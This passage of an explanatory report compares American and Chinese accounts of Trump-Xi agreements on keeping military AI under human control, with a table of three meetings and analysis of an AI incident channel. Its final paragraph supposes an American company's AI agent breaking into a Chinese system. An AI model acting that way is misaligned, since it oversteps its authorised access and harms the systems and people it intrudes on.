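Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further the next day, saying both sides agree that "no major military operation should be launched without a human ...", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor a military agreement.

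| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "SI" and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Joint safety measures to come, and human involvement in major military operations | Xi's call to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control |

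The two accounts of Shenzhen are compatible, since human control of AI could include human control of weapons. But Xi described what the countries should do, while Bessent described something they had already agreed. Until Beijing confirms the military commitment, it is best treated as an American claim about a private conversation.

Bessent's wording is also ambiguous, since he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much weaker limit. A general who orders an attack and then lets a thousand drones choose their own targets would meet the weaker limit. Because the two governments define an autonomous weapon so differently, both could sincerely promise human involvement and still build such drones.

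They also disagree about wider rules. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for joint work on "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump rejected global AI regulation around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

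The incident channel may be the most useful of these steps because it doesn't require either side to reveal its models. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese system, for instance, Washington could call before Beijing had decided how to respond. Chinese officials could then ask for the agent's logs or for the company to shut the agent down, and check whether the intrusion stopped.
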